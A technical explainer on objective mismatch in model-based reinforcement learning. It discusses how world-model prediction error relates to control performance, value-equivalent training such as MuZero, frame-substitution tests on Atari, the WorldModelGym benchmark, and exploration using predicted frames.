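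Planners have the same difficulty. Suppose a planner predicts the cost of each candidate plan and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2*g*, where *g* is the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the candidates. This is because the chosen plan's true cost is at most *g* above its predicted cost, its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, and the best plan's predicted cost is at most *g* above its true cost.

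But average error on recordings puts no limit on *g*, because some candidate plans lead to states that the recordings don't contain. A model can be exactly right on every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. A planner is also more likely to run into such errors than if it chose plans at random, because it favors plans that the model mistakenly rates as good.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so inaccurate models can also work well. If a model overestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount, *g* may be large, but the planner still picks the best plan. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes another case, where a model has large errors only in states that the resulting policy never visits. For a wide range of models, then, the theory doesn't let us infer control performance from prediction error, and we need experiments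 to see how the two are related in practice.

### The experiment that named objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between the loss a dynamics model is trained on and the control performance it is wanted for. The paper's models predict states, which are short lists of positions and velocities, rather than video. This makes the mismatch more striking in one way, because there is no background to waste capacity on and no tiny ball to lose among 33,600 pixels.

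The experiments used two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and a good controller scores about 180. In half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged robot learns to run. The agent learned each task with PETS, a method that trains neural networks to predict a probability distribution over the next state and chooses actions by model-predictive control.

The researchers collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. For each one they measured the average reward over ten trials, and the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to the next states that actually occurred. They calculated the likelihood on three datasets:

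- expert data, from runs with very high reward (2,400 points for cartpole and 3,000 for half-cheetah);
- on-policy data, which PETS collected near the end of a successful run (3,780 and 90,900 points);
- data covering the whole range of states and actions (16,807 and 200,000 points).

The plots show that likelihood was not a reliable guide to reward. On expert data, reward tended to rise with likelihood, though with many exceptions. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and the third dataset showed no clear trend. This makes sense for a task like cartpole, where a good controller keeps the pole near vertical and rarely needs accurate predictions of what happens when the pole is spinning.

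The second experiment tracked 50 cartpole models of each of four types through training. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researchers measured the reward a planner earned using the model. For the two types that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the best validation loss. Reward eventually fell, while validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. The usual practice of keeping the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have selected a worse model for control.

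In the third experiment, they tried to make a good model worse for control without lowering its likelihood. They started with a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 when used for control, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used a search algorithm to find changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on validation data dropped. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the plans made with the two models looked much alike except for a spike at step 25.

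This result proves that two models with the same likelihood can differ greatly in usefulness for control. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model like the broken one, since the search was designed to find one. The first two experiments are better evidence of how often that happens, because nobody was trying to make those models fail.

#### Re-weighting the loss

One response is to give more weight to errors that matter more for control. Lambert and colleagues multiplied each data point's loss by a weight that shrank exponentially with the point's distance from an expert trajectory. The weight was 1 for points on the trajectory and near 0 for those at the far edge of the state space.

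On cartpole this improved the reward when the training set was small. With larger training sets the results varied more. Concentrating the data too closely on the expert trajectory also hurt performance, because the planner tries random variations and the model must predict what happens when the cart strays a little.

A larger limitation is that the method needs a near-optimal trajectory in advance, and an agent that already has one needs a model less. Weighting points by their reward would avoid this, but the researchers expected it to neglect the steps that lead up to a reward. Calculating the validation likelihood on whole trajectories instead of randomly shuffled single steps made it correlate slightly better with the reward.

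### Does the mismatch persist in newer models?

Yu and colleagues argue that relying on FVD or PSNR to judge a world model repeats the same mistake. However, most recent direct tests use models that predict a compressed internal state and don't generate video frames.

In one of these tests, *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) trained an existing model for five more epochs on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The paper decoded the predicted internal states into positions and angles to measure the error in physical units.

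| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

The first epoch reduced prediction error and raised the success rate. After that, the error kept falling but success stayed flat, and the correlation between them was −0.010 across the 15 later checkpoints. Success still had room to improve on starting positions that were rare in the training data, where it began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%, so the task being too easy does not fully explain the plateau. In TwoRoom, where the agent moves through a doorway, five more epochs cut the error by 93%, while success fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise.

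You et al. found a similar pattern on PushT. Three models that differed only in random seed had validation losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates ranging from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. When they measured accuracy on the states reached by the planner's candidate actions, the correlation with success was 0.62.

Both studies are small, and success rates on these tasks are noisy. Cheung and He found that an unchanged model's success rate varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, so a 14-point spread among three models could be partly luck. Noise of that size would also hide a modest relationship between error and success. The results from their first epoch are a reason not to dismiss prediction error altogether, because better prediction seems to help a poor model until something else limits the planner.

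Other evidence fits this reading. You et al. added a loss so that a linear formula could recover the true state from the model's prediction. It raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points on a cube-moving task where the base model succeeded 65% of the time, and by 1.2 points on a task where the base model already succeeded almost every time. Cheung and He applied a related loss to encoded real frames instead of predictions, and found it no better than the same amount of ordinary training. Without that comparison, they would have credited the loss with a large improvement.

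*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compares agents trained to predict their next observation with agents given mismatched observations as the correct answers. The agents given mismatched observations predicted much worse, but they kept a substantial part of the improvement on their tasks over agents with no prediction training, so better prediction can't explain all of the gain.

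### Training a model only for what decisions need

In the proof of the simulation lemma, the model's transition errors enter only through $\mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V]$, the difference between the real and predicted average value of the next state. The lemma bounds this difference by assuming the worst case for $V$. One could instead train the model to make the difference small.

This is the idea of *value-aware model learning*, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017. A later version, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, describe it, uses the agent's current estimate of the value function and minimises

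$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V(\hat{s}')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\right)^2$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is a predicted next state and $s'$ a real one. Unlike pixel error, a value-aware loss can tell a Pong ball three pixels out of place from one on the wrong side of the court, because the small error hardly changes the expected return and the large one may mean a lost point. A wrong background costs nothing if it doesn't affect the return.

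#### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. For a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a number, the *Bellman update* is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

with the action chosen by π. Many reinforcement learning methods find the value of a policy by repeating this update. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

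Suppose that in some state of Pong, the ball will next be either just past the opponent's paddle or just past the agent's, with equal chance whatever the agent does. The first outcome has a value of +1 and the second −1, so the average is 0. Suppose also that a model always predicts a ball in the middle of the court, a state with a value of 0. The predicted video is wrong every time, but its value equals the average value of the real outcomes, so the model is equivalent to the real game for this value function.

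If the agent's task is instead to keep the rally going as long as possible, both real outcomes are worth 0 because they end the rally, while a ball in midcourt is worth, say, 5. The real average is then 0 and the model's is 5, so the two are no longer equivalent.

In general, each added policy or function can rule out some models, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast this happens. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers. If the model must agree with reality for 2 suitably independent policies and 5 independent functions, at most 100 of those numbers remain free, and with 10 independent functions none do.

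They also prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when the network could represent a value-equivalent model. This can happen when capacity is limited, as in the Breakout models that predicted the paddle but not the ball. On two small grid games and cartpole, they compared training for value equivalence with training for likelihood, using models with limited capacity. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited.

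#### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020. It turns the observation into an internal state, and its model updates that state for each candidate action. From each internal state, the network predicts the reward, the value, and the probability of choosing each action. A tree search uses these predictions to choose an action. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, only those three predictions enter the loss. The transition model has no target of its own, so training does not require an internal state to resemble the next observation.

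Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero may work well because it trains on many policies and functions, which restrict the model more than a single value function would. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), applies the principle to policies' actual value functions. According to the economics survey, this version is the closest match to how MuZero trains.

The method has a flaw when the model is stochastic. Voelcker and colleagues show that drawing one sample from the model and comparing its value with the real outcome adds the variance of the model's own predictions to the loss. In the Pong example, a model that correctly predicts +1 or −1 with equal chance has a variance of 1, which raises its loss. The false midcourt prediction has no variance, so its loss is lower. They correct this by drawing several samples, estimating the variance, and subtracting it. This clearly improved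 the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on dog-like robots.

Another approach trains the model and the policy on one shared objective. Eysenbach and colleagues derive one that never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for that return. The model that maximises this objective is intentionally biased towards high returns. If two outcomes with returns of 1 and 3 are equally likely in reality, the model gives them probabilities of ¼ and ¾. The objective remains a lower bound because it also penalises the policy for relying on transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model. In practice, a classifier has to estimate that penalty, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect.

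### Do value-trained models transfer?

A model that learns only what one task needs may be of little use for the next. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and found only weak transfer to tasks it had not trained on. The researchers suspected that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because their features over-represent what mattered for the old ones.

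That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers also blame the training data, which came from the old tasks and would have biased any model. Adding a self-supervised loss, which doesn't depend on reward, helped MuZero with new variations of familiar tasks, but it still had trouble with unseen tasks. Models trained for likelihood can also perform worse when the goal changes. Lambert and colleagues took cartpole models trained for keeping the cart at the centre and used them to move it to other positions. This worked for nearby positions, but performance dropped further out, where there was little data.

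Even within one task, a model can become less reliable when the policy changes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating unseen policies, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero's search partly mitigates this by favouring actions to which the current policy already gives high probability, because the model is more accurate for those actions.

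Many newer systems therefore combine the two kinds of training. They add a second loss to the value loss, which compares the predicted internal state with the encoding of the real next observation. The model can then learn from this comparison before the value estimates are accurate, which is useful when rewards are rare. In experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, agents needed a loss of this kind to make any progress on the humanoid tasks.

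### The Bayesian case for one-step likelihood

There is also an argument that one-step likelihood was the right objective all along. A Bayesian agent doesn't commit to one model. It keeps a probability for every candidate model θ and updates these probabilities with each observed transition:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The product on the right is the one-step likelihood. Wei and colleagues note that, in theory, one-step transitions contain everything such an agent needs from the data to learn the dynamics and choose a policy. The agent picks the policy with the best expected return over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If the recordings don't show what happens in some corner of the court, the candidates' predictions for that corner will differ, and the agent will take that uncertainty into account.

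On this view, the mistake is to plan as if the single most likely candidate were true, instead of considering the whole range. But keeping track of the whole range is generally intractable. The argument also assumes that one of the candidates is correct, whereas Grimm and colleagues assume that the network is too small to represent the environment fully. For video, the second assumption is usually the realistic one.

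A common compromise is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues followed four types of model through training, two of which were ensembles of this kind. The ensemble of probabilistic networks controlled cartpole better than the deterministic models, but its reward and validation loss were still best at different epochs.

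## What happens when a trained controller sees only predicted frames?

A trained controller plays almost as well on predicted frames as on real ones if the model has to predict only a few steps ahead, and in some games it still does far better than random play when the model predicts a hundred steps ahead. Oh and colleagues found this in 2015 by showing only predicted frames to a DQN agent that had learned Atari games from real ones. Their experiment is a *frame-substitution test*, which measures how much return a trained policy still earns when predicted frames replace the real ones.

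### The 2015 models

Both networks follow the design outlined earlier. An encoder compresses recent frames into a list of numbers, *h*, a transformation step combines *h* with the action, and a decoder turns the result into a frame. The feedforward network takes the last four frames at once. The recurrent network takes one frame at a time and carries a memory from step to step, which it first fills from 11 real frames.

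The transformation step was the main novelty. A simpler design would add the effect of the action, as in $h' = Uh + Va + b$, where *a* is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others. But then "up" contributes the same numbers whatever the frame shows. In Pong, "up" should move a paddle in midcourt but not one that is already at the top. Oh and colleagues multiplied instead:

$$h' = W^{dec}\left(W^{enc}h \odot W^{a}a\right) + b$$

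The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so each action rescales the frame's features in its own way. If *h* has 2,048 entries, this version needs about 8.4 million weights, while a separate full matrix for each of 18 actions would need about 75 million. It also lets related actions, such as "left" and "left and fire", share what they have in common. Oh and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that multiplying consistently worked better than attaching the action to the encoded frame.

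The five games were Seaquest, Space Invaders, Freeway, Q\*bert and Ms Pac-Man. The recordings came from a DQN agent that chose a random action a fifth of the time. The first version of the paper, from July 2015, used about 600,000 grey training frames per game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The final version used colour frames.

One baseline was identical to the feedforward network except that it never received the action. The other was at first a linear regression on small image patches, also without the action. In the final version, it was a plain neural network that did receive the action, but in Seaquest it produced only an average image with no objects in it.

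### How far apart were the prediction errors?

The first version of the paper lists the mean squared error for each game. The table shows the errors after 20 predicted steps, multiplied by 10,000, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column shows the better proposed model's lead over the action-blind model, expressed in PSNR.

| Game | Linear regression | Action-blind | Feedforward | Recurrent | Lead over action-blind |
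|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.57 | 5.95 | 3.3 dB |
| Space Invaders | 24.4 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 9.49 | 2.2 dB |
| Freeway | 8.67 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 5.2 dB |
| Q\*bert | 15.1 | 7.48 | 5.18 | 5.41 | 1.6 dB |
| Ms Pac-Man | 13.3 | 9.35 | 7.85 | 8.75 | 0.8 dB |

Oh and colleagues say the gap between their models and the action-blind baseline is not very large except in Seaquest. They say this is because the object the player controls takes up only a small part of the image.

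That description fits the absolute errors better than the ratios. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the action-blind model's total error over a frame is about half the error from one pixel turning from black to white. That left almost no absolute error to remove, but the proposed models still cut it by more than two thirds, so Freeway has the widest gap in decibels. In Ms Pac-Man the gap is small by either measure.

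### Playing from predictions

The test itself went as follows:

1. Give the model real frames, and have it predict the next one.
2. Let the DQN choose an action from the last four predicted frames, with ε at 0.05.
3. Give that action to the model, which predicts the next frame from its own earlier predictions.
4. After *n* steps, reset the model to the true last frames and continue.

The reset in step 4 is *re-anchoring*. Oh and colleagues varied *n* from 1 to 100 and averaged the score over 30 plays. The DQN never receives a real frame.

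The models predict frames but not rewards, so the score most likely came from the real game, running alongside and receiving the same actions. This is an inference, but re-anchoring supports it, because the true last frames must come from a game in which the agent took those actions.

When *n* was only a few steps, the score nearly matched the score with real frames in all five games. It fell as *n* grew, but on long predictions the controller scored much higher with either proposed model than with the baselines. The gap was wider than the differences in squared error would suggest. In three of the five games, the score was still much better than random play at *n* = 100.

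This is likely for the same reason that the gaps in error are small. An action-blind model can correctly predict how the traffic in Freeway or the fish in Seaquest will move, but not how the player's character will respond to the joystick. In one Seaquest example, the player's submarine disappeared from the model's predictions after a few steps. A missing submarine adds little to the pixel error, but it makes it very hard for a DQN to steer.

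In Freeway, the two proposed models, which both receive the action, also ranked differently on pixel error and game score. The feedforward network's error was never higher than the recurrent network's over 20 steps, but the recurrent network scored clearly higher in the game. When a new stage begins, the chicken can't move for nine steps. The feedforward network takes only four frames as input, so it sometimes moves the chicken too early and then loses track of it. These moments are rare in randomly chosen test sequences, so they barely affect the average error.

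Small position errors can matter just as much. In a Ms Pac-Man example, the recurrent network drew the character one or two pixels off. The real character had reached the bottom corridor and could turn left, but the predicted one was still above it and got stuck against a wall.

The results for Space Invaders are more puzzling. Both models had trouble predicting bullets, which a controller has to see to dodge. Yet the first version of the paper lists Space Invaders and Freeway as the games where predictions seemed to replace the real game particularly well. Perhaps this DQN wasn't good at dodging even in the real game. Its best average score was 698, compared with 1,976 for the larger DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. If so, the test didn't reveal a serious fault in the models because the policy made little use of the bullets.

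### WorldModelGym

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark that the AI company announced in June 2026, turns frame substitution into a standard procedure. A policy learns a task in the real environment, and Reka then freezes it. ("Real" here means the original game or simulator, as opposed to the learned model.) The policy plays the task twice:

- In the *direct rollout*, it sees real frames and earns an average return of $R_1$.
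- In the *coupled rollout*, it sees only the model's frames. Each action goes to both the model and the real environment, and the real rewards add up to a return of $R_2$.

The main score is *return retention*, $R_2/R_1$. If a Pong policy wins by 18 points on average with real frames and by 9 with predicted ones, its retention is 9/18, or 0.5.

This ratio can mislead when returns are negative. In Acrobot, which Reka uses to demonstrate the test, the agent loses a point for every step until it swings a two-part arm up to a target height. A policy that takes about 80 steps with real frames and 160 with predicted ones would have a retention of 2, even though it performs much worse with predicted frames. Reka therefore normalises returns using a fixed score range for each task. In Pong, rescaling scores from between −21 and 21 to between 0 and 1 turns returns of 18 and 9 into 0.93 and 0.71, which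 raises retention from 0.5 to 0.77. Two retention figures are comparable only if they use the same range.

It also helps to know how well random play scores. If random actions earn 40% of $R_1$, a retention of 0.45 means the model is nearly useless. Oh and colleagues included the random score in every plot.

WorldModelGym launched with 125 tracks, each a task with its own policy and settings. They include 49 Atari games, 50 robot manipulation tasks from Meta-World and 19 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The rest come from three collections of smaller tasks. A model has to form an internal state from real observations, update that state after an action, and turn it into a frame. It doesn't have to predict rewards, so a pure video generator can be tested if it accepts actions. The test also takes fairly little compute because it needs one model prediction per real step,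 whereas Reka estimates that a sampling planner needs around 10,000 simulated futures per step.

Re-anchoring works much as it did in 2015. At a fixed interval, the model receives the real observations up to that point and updates its internal state, while the policy continues to see only predictions. The benchmark records how much closer the predictions come to reality after each reset, and at which step the predicted and real episodes diverge. These measurements can help a developer find where a model goes wrong.

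The most important difference from the 2015 test is that Reka chooses the policy and the interval. Two laboratories can therefore compare their models months apart, which isn't possible if each uses its own DQN. But a single interval gives less information than the curves from 1 to 100 steps, because two models with the same retention at ten steps could have very different retention at fifty.

#### Is the method new?

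Reka writes that, to its knowledge, no existing benchmark sends the same actions through a model and a live environment and scores the effect on behaviour. This may be true of public benchmarks with fixed policies and a shared leaderboard. But Oh and colleagues ran a coupled rollout as an experiment in 2015, if the scores in their tests came from the real game. Reka's announcement compares WorldModelGym with video-quality scores and planning tests, but doesn't mention their work.

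Reka has since changed the method. In the later version that Reka describes, no policy plays from predicted frames. The model starts from a short history of observations and predicts the total reward of five fixed action sequences, four of them similar and one random. The benchmark selects the sequence with the highest prediction and looks up what it earned in the real environment. The score is

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best return} - \text{return of the selected sequence}}{\text{best return} - \text{return of the random sequence}}$$

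In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Selecting the second-best gives a regret of 348/587, or 0.59. Reka describes a score of 1 as no better than random, meaning no better than the random sequence. Picking blindly among the five gives an average regret of 0.58 here, so a model that always selected the second-best sequence would do slightly worse than that.

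The later version tests whether a model can compare different actions, which frame substitution doesn't. But it requires the model to predict reward, so a generator that produces only video can't be tested. Reka also notes that the new test is open-loop and doesn't capture how an agent and a model interact over a long episode. The leaderboard, which opened on July 28, 2026, uses the later version. The original announcement gives no retention figures for any model, so the best evidence of how retention falls with longer prediction is still the 2015 Atari experiment.

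### Other substitution tests

A policy that learns together with its model can get by with surprisingly poor predictions. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained a policy and a model together on a cartpole task in which the agent must first swing the pole up. At each step, the policy received the real observation with probability *p* and the model's output otherwise. Each real observation also reset the model, re-anchoring it at random intervals. The real environment supplied the reward, and the observations were positions and speeds, not images.

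With *p* at 10%, or one real observation every ten steps on average, the agent still solved the task. At 5%, it succeeded about half the time. But training did not reward accurate prediction, and the models had odd physics. In one, the pole came to rest at a tilt. The policy did well partly because it had adapted to the model's errors as they trained together. Reka and Oh and colleagues prevented this by freezing the policy before using it with the model.

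The Pong study described earlier, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, shows that a world model's flaws can stay hidden until an outside policy plays in it. The games looked consistent when each of the five agents' own policies played in its model. But when an outside policy played from the generated frames, the ball disappeared in one model, the player's paddle disappeared in another, and the ball reversed direction for no reason in a third. The researchers didn't run a real game alongside the generated ones, so they had no return to compare.

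*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four versions of RT-1, a robot policy from Google, in five world models. The versions differed in skill. Each started from a real image and then saw only generated frames for up to 113 steps while it tried to open or close a drawer. The researchers compared the success rates in each world model with published rates for physical robots. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points for their own model, InertialWorld, and between 20.6 and 42.1 for the other four.

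These averages are based on 18 attempts per policy and task. If the true success rate is near 50%, even a perfect simulator would miss it by about 9 points on average by chance. The best model is clearly better than the worst, but its 5.5-point lead over the runner-up is uncertain. A matching success rate also doesn't prove that the same attempts succeeded, and the researchers interpret the gaps only as a measure of how well each model reproduces a policy's overall success rate.

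| Test | Policy | Source of the score | When the model gets real observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Frozen DQN | Real game (inferred) | Every 1 to 100 steps |
| Freeman and colleagues | Trained with the model | Real environment | At random |
| Reka, original version | Frozen, set by the benchmark | Real environment | At a fixed interval |
| *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* | Frozen, from outside | None; inspection by eye | At the start |
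| *Inertial Video World Models* | Four frozen RT-1 policies | Success in generated episodes, compared with real robots | At the start |

### How much does the result depend on the policy?

One of the paper's reviewers in 2015 thought that a test with a trained controller was harder to interpret than a test of planning with the model would have been. The concern was reasonable, because the score depends on both the model and the controller.

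If a policy's actions depend little on the screen, any model will look good. Random play gets the same return whatever frames the model predicts, so its retention is about 1 even if the model shows a blank screen. Reka uses only competent policies for this reason, but competence isn't always enough. In Freeway, a policy that always held the joystick up would still get some chickens across the road, and no prediction error could change its score.

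Conversely, a policy trained only on real frames may fail when the colours are slightly off or the edges slightly soft, even if every object is in the right place. Low retention would then reflect a fragile policy rather than bad dynamics in the model. Re-anchoring at every step helps check for this, because a one-step prediction has the model's visual style but little accumulated error. In the 2015 test, scores stayed close to normal when predictions covered only a few steps, so the look of the frames evidently did little harm.

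That test was also lenient because the models were trained on recordings of the researchers' own DQN, and the controller appears to have been the same agent with fewer random actions. The models therefore mostly had to predict a style of play they had already seen. Chiappa and colleagues ran their human-play test partly to show how well a model predicts play under other policies.

#### Chance events

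Even a perfect model can have low retention in a game with randomness. If a fish is equally likely to enter from the left or the right, the model can predict those odds correctly and still draw the fish on the left in an episode where it enters from the right, so the policy turns the wrong way.

Suppose that at each step there is a probability *q* that something happens in the real game which the model gets wrong purely by chance. After *k* steps, the predicted game still matches the real one with probability $(1-q)^k$. If re-anchoring takes place every *n* steps, the average share of steps with a match is

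$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.02, this is 90% for *n* = 10 but 43% for *n* = 100, even though the model is equally good in both cases.

*A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann, 2017) added reward prediction to the feedforward design of Oh and colleagues and tested it on the same five games, using recorded actions. In Freeway, the predicted total reward was still exactly right about 80% of the time after 51 steps. In Seaquest, it was right only about 40% of the time after 26 steps, and the model tended to predict too little reward. The researchers suggest that divers and submarines appeared in different places in the predicted game than in the recording, so shots that had hit their targets in the recording now missed. In a frame-substitution test, the same mismatch makes shots aimed at predicted targets miss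 the real ones.

Frequent re-anchoring reduces the effect of chance, but it also hides compounding errors, which are often what the tester wants to measure. A better solution would be to compare a learned model's $R_2$ with a baseline other than $R_1$. To get this baseline, the policy could play from the frames of a second copy of the real game, started from the same position but with different random events, and re-anchored just as often. Its return would show how well a perfect model could do.

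#### States the policy never visits

A frame-substitution test covers only the situations that one policy reaches and the actions it takes there, so retention can be high even if the model is badly wrong about everything else. For example, a model of Pong might predict that the ball always bounces back on the player's side, whether or not the paddle is there. A policy that never misses the ball would keep its full score with this model, because the ball always does bounce back in its games. But a planner using the same model would predict that every action returns the ball, so it would have no basis for moving the paddle.

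## Can predicted frames guide an agent's exploration?

Predicted frames can guide exploration, in some games about as well as real frames. Oh and colleagues showed this in 2015 with an agent that predicted one step ahead for each action and tried the one with the least familiar result. This test compares the model's predictions for different actions from the same state, whereas frame substitution follows a single policy's actions.

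### Why random exploration is slow

A DQN agent explores by occasionally taking a random action, but random actions tend to undo each other. Suppose the chicken in Freeway has to take *L* steps up to cross the road, and at each step it goes up, goes down or stays put with equal chance. On average it needs 3*L*(*L* + 1)/2 steps to get across. For a road 50 steps wide, that is about 3,800 steps instead of 50.

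In the real game, cars also knock the chicken back. With random exploration, Oh and colleagues' agent took about 460,000 steps to earn its first reward, or eight and a half hours of play at 15 steps a second. When predicted frames guided its exploration, it took 86 steps, or less than six seconds. Each figure seems to come from a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Choosing the least familiar frame

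They called the method *informed exploration*. The agent keeps its last *d* frames in memory, 200 of them in Q\*bert and 20 in the other games. At each step:

1. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action that the DQN rates highest, as usual.
2. Otherwise, the model predicts the next frame for every available action.
3. The agent adds up how similar each predicted frame is to the frames in memory.
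4. It takes the action with the lowest total.

If $x^{(a)}$ is the predicted frame for action *a* and $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(d)}$ are the frames in memory, the total is

$$n_D(x^{(a)}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} k(x^{(a)}, x^{(i)}), \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j \min\left(\max\left((x_j-y_j)^2-\delta,\,0\right),1\right)\right)$$

The function *k* is a Gaussian kernel with a cap on how much each pixel *j* can contribute. The researchers set σ to 100, and δ to 0 in Freeway and 50 elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 255, a δ of 50 means that a difference of 7 levels counts as 0 (since 7² = 49) and a difference of 8 counts as 1. In effect, the inner sum is the number of pixels that clearly differ, so if there are *m* of them, the similarity is $e^{-m/100}$.

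For example, in a simplified Freeway with no cars, the chicken covers 25 pixels. It is now in lane 1, and the four frames in memory show it at the kerb three times and in lane 1 once. If the chicken is in the same place in the predicted frame and a remembered frame, their similarity is 1. Otherwise, 50 pixels differ and the similarity is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

| Action | Predicted position | Total similarity |
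|---|---|---|
| Up | Lane 2 | 4 × 0.61 = 2.43 |
| Stay | Lane 1 | 1 + 3 × 0.61 = 2.82 |
| Down | Kerb | 3 + 0.61 = 3.61 |

The agent goes up. Lane 2 then enters the memory, which makes lane 3 the least familiar place at the next exploratory step.

Putting the cars back doesn't favour any action, because they move in the same way whatever the chicken does and so alter the same pixels in all three predictions. For the same reason, leaving a car out of the predictions usually does no harm. But if a model ignored the action, it would predict the same frame three times, and the agent couldn't use the predictions to choose an action. The test therefore depends more on whether the predictions respond to actions than on whether the background is accurate.

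### Results with the model and with the real game

Oh and colleagues trained a DQN with each kind of exploration. They also ran informed exploration using the true next frame for every action, taken from the emulator that runs the game. The table gives average scores over 100 plays, with standard errors in brackets.

| Game | Random exploration | Informed, learned model | Informed, emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
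| Seaquest | 13,119 (538) | 13,265 (577) | 13,002 (498) |
| Space Invaders | 698 (20) | 681 (23) | 708 (17) |
| Freeway | 30.9 (0.2) | 32.2 (0.2) | 32.2 (0.2) |
| Q\*bert | 3,876 (106) | 8,238 (498) | 7,969 (496) |
| Ms Pac-Man | 2,281 (53) | 2,522 (57) | 2,702 (92) |

The emulator column helps separate the model's faults from those of the exploration rule. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, even perfect predictions brought no clear gain, so the rule was of little use and we can learn almost nothing about the model from the scores. In Freeway and Q\*bert, the rule helped, and the learned model did as well as the emulator. In Ms Pac-Man, the model achieved 241 of the emulator's 421 extra points. The 180-point gap has a standard error of about 108, so it may be due to chance.

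The standard errors cover variation between plays, not between training runs, so the smaller gains are less certain than they look. The size of the benefit also depends on when it is measured. In Freeway, informed exploration found the first reward thousands of times sooner but raised the final score by only 1.3 points, because the DQN with random exploration eventually found the reward too and had time to learn from it.

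This test is also much easier for a model than long rollouts. For speed, the researchers trained a separate network on grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, using only a one-step loss. It always predicted a single step from real frames, so its errors could not compound.

### Exploring a maze with whole action sequences

Chiappa and colleagues compared sequences of actions instead of single ones. Their agent moved through randomly generated 3D mazes with a first-person view. It could go forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. It sampled random sequences of actions, used the model to predict where each would lead, and compared the predictions with the last ten frames it had seen. It then followed a sequence predicted to lead to something unfamiliar.

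The researchers measured the share of the maze that the agent visited over time, averaged over ten mazes. This measures exploration more directly than a game score does, because it doesn't depend on how well a DQN learns afterwards. Their baseline was the best random agent they could find, which picked a new action with probability 0.7 at each step. The agent with the model covered more of the maze and moved faster and more smoothly through corridors. However, its memory held only ten frames, so it could go down the same corridor twice.

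Looking further ahead made it worse. Five actions give 15,625 possible sequences of six steps, and sampling more than about 100 of them made little difference. But when the sequences were much longer than six steps, performance fell sharply, and for deep simulations the choices were no better than random. The reason is in the following averages:

| | 6 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from memory, least to most novel sequence | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
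| Prediction error | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The agent chooses between sequences by comparing their novelty. The differences in novelty hardly grew, while the prediction error more than doubled. Even at six steps, the error was slightly larger than the spread in novelty. Much of the error, such as general blur, was probably common to all the sequences and so didn't affect their ranking.

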